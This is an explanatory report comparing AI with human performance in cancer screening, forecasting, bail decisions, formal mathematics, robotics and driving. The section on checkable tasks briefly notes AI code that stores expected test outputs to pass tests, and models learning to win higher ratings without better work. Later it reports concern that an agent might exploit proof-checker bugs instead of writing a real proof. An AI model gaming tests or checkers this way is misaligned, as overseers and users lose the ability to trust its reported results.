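To succeed, the trial had to show that AI support did not raise interval cancers by more than 20%. It did, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. That range includes no difference, so the 12% fall in the table could be due to chance.

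The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. The expert panel paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, and a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload. Sensitivity is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening detected, which with AI was 6.4 out of 7.95 per 1,000 women, or 80.5%. Finding more cancers therefore raises sensitivity even if some of them would never have caused harm. The panel thinks overdiagnosis is unlikely to explain the increase, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. A clear fall in interval cancers would have been stronger evidence.

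MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, so it can't show how AI would do alone. Evidence on that comes mostly from running systems over old scans. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested a newer version of the system used in MASAI on Norwegian records. The system gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had caught at screening, and to 44.5% of those that came to light only later, after radiologists had cleared the women. The second figure suggests that the cleared scans often contained some sign of cancer, although a high score only sends an examination for closer reading and is not a diagnosis.

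### Forecasting the weather

AI has also done well in weather forecasting, where it is compared with conventional physics-based computer models rather than with people. The conventional models divide the atmosphere into cells and use equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate how each cell will change. An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next, without using those equations.

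*Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes GenCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. The researchers trained GenCast on weather from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on weather from 2019 against the leading physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GenCast was more accurate on 97.2% of the 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time tested, and it produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip. In February 2025, the European centre began running its own AI model alongside its physics-based one.

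These results show that learning from enough past cases can produce better forecasts than explicit knowledge of causes, at least in ordinary weather. The AI models still rely on physics-based models, which helped produce the historical record used for training and usually help produce the estimate of current conditions that each forecast starts from. The results don't show that AI outperforms human forecasters, whose job includes interpreting the output of such models and deciding whom to warn.

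### Forecasting world events

Elections, wars and interest rates offer far fewer comparable cases than mammograms or weather, and for a long time people were clearly better than AI systems at forecasting them. The strongest human baseline is *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with AI systems on events that have not happened yet, so the systems cannot have memorised the answers.

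The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that superforecasters still outperformed every model in October 2025. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top entry, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several language models.

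ForecastBench has two types of question. Dataset questions are about how a published series, such as a share price, will move. Forecasters do well on these by looking up many figures and working out how often something has happened before, and AI systems matched the superforecasters on them in May. Market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their chances, and more often concern one-off events. In July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions as well, the first named system to do so, but the gap was small enough that chance could easily explain it.

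The human baseline in this comparison is weak. The superforecasters made their forecasts only once, in July 2024. The institute uses statistical adjustments to compare them with systems answering different questions two years later. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that they had worked largely alone and with little chance to update their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. The company has a commercial interest, but its objection is sound. The physicians barred from using search engines were at a similar disadvantage. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

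Good Judgment also raised the possibility that AI systems were copying market prices. For each market question, participants see an existing forecast, the market price from ten days before their own forecasts are due. The predictions of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated that repeating the price would score 70.9 on ForecastBench's scale, where answering 50% to everything scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In August, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

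Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so most of their apparent skill came from the market. The superforecasters had the price too, and some cited it in their reasoning. The benchmark therefore mainly measures how much a forecaster adds to the market price, and the best AI system and the best people are about equal at this.

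A second competition avoids the old baseline. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly pits ten professional forecasters against automated forecasters, or bots, on the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, neither distinguishable from zero. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so the near tie holds only for the best bots.

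The blogger Scott Alexander writes that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. His claim goes slightly further than the Metaculus results. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he asks how far this success will carry over to other questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. These are harder to score because, if the election goes the other way, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

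### Broken legs

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for human judgement. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula, so anyone who knows about this one should ignore its prediction.

The argument is correct, and professionals often appeal to it when they overrule a formula. Whether this improves accuracy depends on how well they recognise real exceptions. If a formula gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and a professional reverses 20 of its answers at random, on average four reversals will correct a mistake and 16 will create one, leaving 68 right. To match the formula's accuracy, the professional must be right in half of the reversals, although only a fifth of the formula's answers are wrong.

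Most people who have been studied are poor at judging when to overrule a statistical formula. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reviewed the evidence and concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula do so too often. Extra information doesn't reliably help either. In the meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, professionals did worse relative to formulas when the information included an interview, even though an interview might be expected to reveal facts that justify an exception.

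Hiring shows the same pattern. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that used a test to recommend applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who overruled the test more often hired workers who left sooner.

People are better at overruling a formula when it omits a plain, decisive fact, such as a broken leg when the formula predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. A vague sense that a case is special is a much poorer reason to overrule it. Language models have narrowed this human advantage because they can take account of a broken leg even though a formula has no input for it, but someone still has to notice the injury and tell the model.

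### Changed conditions

Anything that learns from past cases may fail when new cases differ from them. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun and colleagues removed all the strongest tropical cyclones from an AI model's training data, then used the model to forecast some. The storms it predicted were too weak. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, the model could apply what it had learned from the other oceans.

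*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that leading AI models of the time tended to forecast record heat as too cool and record cold as too warm. This gives some support to Felin and Holweg's argument that causal theories allow predictions beyond what past data can support, although the better forecasts came from computer models with the theory built in, not from people.

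An AI system's accuracy can also change when it is used in a new place. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, measured accuracy as the chance that a system scores a random scan with cancer above a random scan without it, so guessing would get 0.5. The pooled figure for AI alone was 0.89, but the review's estimate for a new screening programme ranges from 0.73 to 0.96. The review recommends that every programme test a system on its own patients before using it.

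There is less evidence that people cope better. Good Judgment points to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when markets shifted towards expecting no further rises in US interest rates. Its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right, but this is one episode, chosen by the company itself. Dawes had noted that unaided judgement usually starts out less accurate than a formula, so people overtake the formula only if it deteriorates faster than they do. The cyclone experiment shows how badly a learned model can deteriorate, but it included no human forecasters, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

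### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Some data are missing because of an earlier decision. A court can see whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge released them, and a bank sees repayments only from people it lent to. This is the *selective labels* problem, and it can make an algorithm look better than it is.

A judge can use information that an algorithm's data don't contain, which can make the algorithm underestimate risk. In a hypothetical group of 100 young defendants, 40 have family in the courtroom. If released, 10% of those 40 would miss their trial, compared with 40% of the other 60. The judge releases only the 40. The records then show that young defendants miss trial 10% of the time, and an algorithm with no data about families would apply that figure to all 100, although the true rate if all were released would be 28%.

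In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of several hundred thousand bail cases in New York City, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. They could check its predictions only for defendants whom judges had released, so they made use of differences in leniency between judges, who receive cases more or less at random. Starting with the people lenient judges had released, the algorithm picked the riskiest to jail until it had jailed as large a share as a stricter judge. At that rate, its choices led to fewer missed court dates than the stricter judges' own.

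In a broader simulation, which had to estimate outcomes for people who were never released, missed court dates fell by up to 24.7% with no increase in the jail population, or the jail population fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed dates. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm rated in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. Predictions can't settle how many missed dates would justify keeping one more person in jail, because that is a value judgement.

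The judges had information the algorithm lacked, such as how defendants behaved in court, so they could in principle have done better. But on average, this information seems to have misled them. Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model that predicted the judges' decisions, and it outperformed the judges, just as the formulas copied from people's judgments outperformed those people in Dawes's table.

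Judges differ, though, in how well they overrule an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm would have. The other 90% did worse, and most judges' overrides were no better than random.

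## Solving problems whose answers can be checked

A *checkable task* is one whose answer a person or program can confirm easily and objectively. For example, most people need several minutes to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 83 and 97 work. Other examples include writing formal proofs, writing code that must pass a set of tests, and finding the keys to most ciphers. Forecasts are harder to check, because a forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance may be right to do so even if it never happens. Telling a good forecaster from a lucky one therefore takes many outcomes. AI systems made some of their most striking progress of 2026 on checkable tasks, partly because a checker helps an AI system both in training and in use.

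### Training on verified answers

A language model first learns to predict text. This teaches it what solutions usually look like, but not whether a particular one is right. With a checker, developers can add a second stage, called reinforcement learning. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a typical version works like this:

1. The model writes 16 solutions, which differ because it picks its words partly at random.
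2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and awards 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. If four solutions are right, the average score is 0.25. Each right solution is then 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it.
4. The training software adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce reasoning like that in the right solutions, and less likely to produce reasoning like that in the wrong ones.
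5. The process repeats over many thousands of problems.

Developers can train a model using only problems and a way of checking answers, without showing it how to solve them, so it can practise far more than any student. But if all its solutions to a problem are wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing, so the problems have to be difficult ones that it can sometimes solve. The model also learns only what the checker measures. A program that stores the expected outputs of its tests passes them without doing the job, which is one reason AI-written code still needs review.

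For an essay or a business plan, developers have to use ratings from people or other models instead. These ratings are less reliable, and a model can learn to get higher ratings without doing better work.

### Ninety attempts

A checker also helps once a model is in use. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance that 90 attempts all fail is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%, so the chance of at least one success is about 99%. With a perfect checker, the system can discard the failures and return a correct answer.

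Without a checker, the system can't tell which of its 90 answers are right. If it picks one at random, its chance of success is back to 5%. Picking the most common answer works if the mistakes are all different. But if one mistake is easy to make and turns up 20 times, the system will pick it over the right answer, which turns up only four or five times.

In practice, attempts at the same problem are often not independent. A system that always solves 5% of problems and never solves the rest also has an average success rate of 5%, but it would not solve any more of them if it had 90 attempts at each.

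Real checkers can also make mistakes, and harder problems need more reliable checkers. If a system succeeds on 5% of its attempts and the checker accepts one in every 100 wrong answers, about 84% of the accepted answers will be right. On a harder problem, where the system succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only about 9% will be right, because there are far more wrong answers for each right one.

People also benefit from being able to check their answers, but a mathematician might make only a few serious attempts at a famous problem in a career, while a company can run thousands at the same time with AI.

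### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them, which can take experts months. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers generally do this checking because there are so many steps. Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs, and it includes a program that checks them. Human experts vet the definitions and theorems in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

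Until recently, writing formal proofs was slow work for specialists. In September 2026, an internal model at Anthropic wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the only theorem not yet formalised on a list of 100 that had served as a benchmark for 20 years. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been formalising a more modern proof himself, announced the result in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The model was translating a proof that mathematicians found in the 1990s, which is a different task from finding a new one.

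AI systems have become much better at solving problems whose answers can be checked. One measure is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most, predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. His review of 18 months of forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

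In 2026, AI systems also solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in May an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture about distances between points. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. In October, the company released hundreds of results at once. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) concluded in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems", with or without the proof assistant Lean.

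### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers grow, but the gaps between them look erratic. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number. For a million, it gives about 78,628, while the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number. For a million, it implies an error below 550.

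In its original form, the Riemann hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, lie on a single line in the complex plane (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Few had expected it so soon. Williams reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

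Alpöge chose the problem, which had interested him since he was a student. By his account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This took months of repeated work, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to reporting collected in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). The proof therefore shows what an expert and an AI system can do together, but not how far Claude would have got with only the statement of the problem.

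People had also written that statement in Lean well before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added it to Mathlib. That work matters because Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement it is given, so a mistake in the statement can make the proof worthless.

Another of Buzzard's posts, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A careless Lean version that allows any "natural numbers" is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this error in two lines of code. But an AI system had recently formalised another theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines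 of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who had checked them all carefully.

Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines long, so nobody could check it by reading. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

- **The statement is right.** Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's version.
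- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
- **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The last check was necessary because checkers are software and can have bugs. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding these bugs during 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had never seen an agent try this without being told to. Still, he had just built a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and the volunteers used it on Alpöge's code.

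Nobody has yet explained the proof. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how far people had "digested" them, and put this one last (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). He expected people to take some time to digest it, but noted that mathematicians could at least ask the human author for help.

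### Faster algorithms

AI systems also overturned two widespread beliefs in theoretical computer science, the study of how much work a computer needs to solve a problem. One was about logic puzzles in which each variable must be set to true or false so that a list of conditions is met. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Cleverer methods take fewer steps than trying them all, but the belief, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was that on the hardest puzzles every method must take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

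On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof by one of its models that this hypothesis is false, along with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard, and those arguments no longer hold. The result does not show that P equals NP, which would mean that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). Whether P equals NP is still an open question.

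People seem to have contributed less to finding this result than Alpöge did to the Riemann proof. Anthropic, which published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. But people had posed the question and did much of the work of interpreting the answer. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

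In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculated how the algorithm would behave in practice, which OpenAI's paper had not stated. He found that even the better of its two versions tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle, so the algorithm is useless as software, although the refutation is important in theory. Szeider also confirmed that the Lean statement was correct, though it covered a slightly weaker result than the paper's main theorem.

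The other belief concerned multiplying two large grids of numbers, a central operation in scientific computing and AI. With the method taught in schools, doubling the width of the grids multiplies the work by eight, or 2³. Over decades, researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the minimum to be 2.

OpenAI's AI-generated proof of November 2026 established that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so doubling the width of very large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) notes that outside researchers have since found their own proofs that a method this fast exists. The other half of the result, that no method can do better, is more surprising because it covers even algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

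### Old ciphers

A solution to a cipher is usually easy to check, even without a formal checker like Lean, because a wrong key produces gibberish instead of sentences that fit the period and the people involved. This test is weaker than a formal proof, since several keys might give readable text when the message is very short.

In autumn 2026, people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of historical ciphers, AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings'* (2026). The engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. The comparison is with everyone who had tried the ciphers before, and for many of the letters nobody knows how many people tried or how hard they worked.

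### Searching for curves

Even in mathematics, a good checker and a lot of computing power are sometimes not enough. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Its rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all its solutions in fractions, except for at most a finite number. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and mathematicians have searched for decades for curves of higher rank. Once someone has found 30 independent solutions, it is routine to confirm that the curve has rank at least 30, so the problem suits repeated attempts.

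The record rank had been at least 29 since 2024. In August 2026, Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude had beaten the old record in days. People using AI have since found thousands more curves with ranks that high. By one estimate, they have searched about 10¹⁹ curves, and three had a rank of at least 32.

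All the record curves came from a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. Elkies found a geometric surface that yields curves of unusually high rank when sliced in the right way. In October, he and two colleagues, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li, regained the record with a curve of rank 32. AI greatly increased the number of curves people could examine, but Elkies had already worked out where to search.

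Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Searching can't settle the question, because finding one more curve doesn't show that ranks rise forever. Mathematicians told Quanta Magazine, in an article published on 19 November, a day before the Riemann proof, that an answer would need a new idea and that there was no sign of any human or computer having one. Tao had said in March that the Riemann hypothesis was prized partly because solving it would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. It has since been proved, so the lack of an idea about ranks is only weak evidence that AI systems can't produce one.

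### Does AI lack critical thinking?

By late 2026, AI systems had written mathematical proofs in which every step passed the strictest checks available. The AILit Framework tells schools that AI lacks critical thinking "despite simulating" it. If this means that AI systems are bad at constructing or criticising arguments, the claim was false for mathematics by then.

AI models could also find flaws in other people's work. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, as Torres recounts, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

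Counting the proofs can overstate a system's own judgement, however. If a system makes thousands of attempts and Lean rejects all but one, Lean has done much of the error-checking. AI work that no program has checked is a better test of that judgement. More than half of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release came without Lean code, and OpenAI had retracted three of those by 12 November because of a sign error, according to Buzzard's Xena post. This is a low rate so far, but a month is a short time for mathematicians to read hundreds of papers.

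Lean code doesn't always match the paper it accompanies. Buzzard counted about 38 of 290 theorems for which the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The result can still be true, but readers can't assume that Lean checked the argument they are reading.

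Another reply is that correct answers do not show understanding. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can verify without grasping it, from an intelligible one, which lets mathematicians see why something is true and use the ideas elsewhere. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without understanding its main ideas, but AI can now produce a logical proof that is not intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI gave an answer to Navier–Stokes but not yet a solution.

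The argument is persuasive about what mathematicians want from a proof. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) had warned that an AI-generated answer of this kind could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. But the argument doesn't establish whether the AI system understands anything, because a system could have understanding and still produce a proof people can't read, or lack it and produce a clear one.

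But the framework's statement needs at least an exception for mathematics if it is used as a guide to what AI can do. It is unclear how much wider the exception should be. Williams suggests that AI models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Much of the critical thinking that schools teach concerns newspaper articles, historical sources and political speeches, and no program can check whether a pupil or an AI system has judged these correctly.

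## Seeing, moving and learning in unfamiliar surroundings

*Moravec's paradox* is the observation that machines can easily do some tasks that adults find hard, while tasks a small child finds easy can be very hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

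Moravec's paradox is a pattern drawn from striking examples rather than a law. Many tasks, such as adding small numbers, are easy for both people and machines, and many others, such as predicting share prices, are hard for both. Still, Moravec described an early case of the jagged frontier.

### Three explanations

Moravec's explanation was that animals have been evolving the ability to sense and move for hundreds of millions of years, whereas he thought abstract reasoning might be less than 100,000 years old. People find walking and seeing easy because of this long evolution, but they can't explain how they do it. That was a serious obstacle when programmers had to write every rule themselves. It matters less for systems that learn from examples, because nobody has to describe the skill.

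Examples of physical skills are scarce, though. Language models learn from trillions of words that people wrote for their own purposes, but hardly anyone records how firmly they grip a wet glass. Robot developers therefore have to produce much of their data themselves, often by steering robots through the same task repeatedly. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a robot model that learned from over 100,000 hours of real-world robot movement. A child awake for 12 hours a day would need almost 23 years to get that much practice.

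Video could make up some of the shortage. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the video generator Veo 3 could simulate buoyancy and solve mazes without training on those tasks. But video doesn't record force, such as how hard a hand grips a glass.

The third explanation is that mistakes do more damage in the physical world. A language model can write 16 wrong solutions to a mathematics problem without harming anything, but a robot practising with wine glasses breaks some of them. The robot also can't practise faster than its arm can move. Training in a simulator avoids the breakages, but the robot may then fail when real friction or lighting differs from the simulation.

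The paradox has weakened most for perception. AI systems now transcribe speech, recognise faces and, as the Swedish screening trial showed, help radiologists find cancers. Movement has improved more slowly.

### Robots in the home

Robots succeed in only 12% of household tasks, according to Stanford HAI, compared with 89.4% on RLBench, a simulated test of robot arms. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the lower figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark built around 1,000 household activities, on which the best team fully completed 12.4% of tasks. Stanford HAI calls these "real household tasks", but BEHAVIOR-1K is also a simulation, so the difference between simulation and real homes can't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that household activities are longer and more varied.

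Longer tasks are harder because errors accumulate. A robot that succeeds at 80% of steps and can't recover from a failure will complete a ten-step task about 11% of the time. The robot model in *ZimaBlue* (2026) averaged 78.1% on single-step tasks in RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and closed the fridge in 96% of attempts. On multi-step tasks, it scrubbed a chopping board 90% of the time but packed identical lunches only 6% of the time. Xiaomi's model averaged 57.4% on the same benchmark, 10.8 percentage points above the previous best method.

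*PAIR* (2026), a harder test that appeared in November, tried six versions of robot models on requests that people might make of a household robot. The requests needed 9.9 subtasks on average, and none of the models completed any of the 120 test episodes. Subtasks that involved placing an object succeeded 1.2% of the time. Most of the failures happened because the robot had already failed to pick the object up or open a door. The models still failed when the researchers gave them a correct plan, so working out what to do was not their only problem. Human operators had completed every task when recording the training examples.

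Planning is also difficult for robots. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues, 2026) tested planning methods in 1,350 simulated episodes in which a robot's memory of the home could be wrong. The best method completed 45.3% of tasks in full and 71.7% of the work on average. Starting with an accurate memory did not always help.

Results on physical robots look better when the tasks are short and familiar. Robot arms in *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) succeeded in 92.5% of attempts at such tasks and 72% at tasks needing two arms. The robots in *LM-X* (2026) averaged 80% on two tasks and 85% on three others, but only after developers trained the model on each task. These experiments ran only 10 or 20 trials per task, so the success rates are imprecise. For example, nine successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere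 from about 56% to more than 99%.

Margondai and colleagues set the human score for household tasks at 100% because people do them routinely. People sometimes make mistakes, so a measured score would be lower, but it would hardly change the ranking.

### Driverless cars

Driving is the physical task where the case that AI systems outperform people is strongest. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 the American company Waymo reached about 450,000 driverless trips a week across five US cities, and the Chinese service Apollo Go completed 11 million driverless rides. Most of these cars operate where the weather is generally good, and people off-site can take over when necessary.

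Driving is in some ways easier for machines than housework. Roads have standard markings and shared rules, and a company can choose which streets its cars use. A car also has to avoid touching things, whereas a household robot has to handle them.

A fair comparison of crash rates between human drivers and driverless cars has to account for where each drives. In an invented example, human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs. They do 30% of their driving in the centre, so their overall rate is 3.2. A driverless fleet does 90% of its driving in the centre and has an overall rate of 4.0, which is 25% higher. But if people split their driving between the two areas as the fleet does, their rate would be 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6, and the fleet's rate is 29% lower than that. Researchers can adjust for road type, time of day or weather in the same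 way if they have human crash rates for each condition.

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a comparison of this kind in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January of that year. The researchers took the human rates from police-reported crashes in the areas where Waymo operated. They left out motorways and gave more weight to the places where Waymo's cars drove most. Compared with the human rates, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

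Differences in crash reporting also bias the comparison. Human drivers often don't tell the police about minor crashes, while US rules require driverless car companies to report far more of theirs, so uncorrected figures make driverless cars look worse than they are.

Kusano and colleagues work for the company whose cars they assessed, and the cars drove too few miles to compare deaths. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would be expected to have less than one death over the distance the cars covered. The human baseline also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, so it is easier to beat than a sober and attentive driver would be. It is still the right baseline for deciding whether driverless taxis would make a city's streets safer.

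### How machines see

Waymo's cars use radar and laser sensors as well as cameras, so they sense the road differently from a human driver. Even systems that use only ordinary photographs can interpret them differently from people. In a 2019 experiment, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and image classifiers pictures such as a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People nearly always went by shape and answered "cat", while the classifiers, trained on a standard collection of photographs, more often went by texture and answered "elephant". Later systems rely more on shape.

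In September 2026, US researchers found that current AI models do not perceive visual objects as people do, despite training on huge numbers of photographs taken by people, according to the Ukrainian news report *«Зрение» искусственного интеллекта оказалось гораздо хуже человеческого, установили ученые* (Ракурс). The headline describes AI "vision" as much worse than human vision, but a system that relies on unusual features may still classify more pictures correctly than a person does. The difference matters most for predicting errors, since the system may misclassify a picture that is obvious to a person.

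On the ClockBench test, the best model in Stanford HAI's report read 50.1% of analogue clocks correctly, compared with 90.1% for people. The figure predates the leading models of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed.

### Games without instructions

A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has to handle objects and work out how things there behave. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests only the second ability. It consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. A player can press a few keys or select a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting and watching what changes. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They are turn-based, so fast reflexes don't help.

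ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how the games were tested and scored. Apart from easy opening levels, random play should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. The score rewards economy of moves:

1. For each level, the baseline is the number of moves made by roughly the median player among the people who completed it.
2. The scorer divides this baseline by the AI system's number of moves and squares the result. If people need 10 moves, a system that takes 20 earns 25% and one that takes 100 would earn 1%. There is a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline.
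3. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes five fifteenths.
4. The final score is the average over all the games.

A system can therefore score low despite a fair amount of success. A system that completed the first four of five levels, each in twice as many moves as the baseline, would score about 17% for that game.

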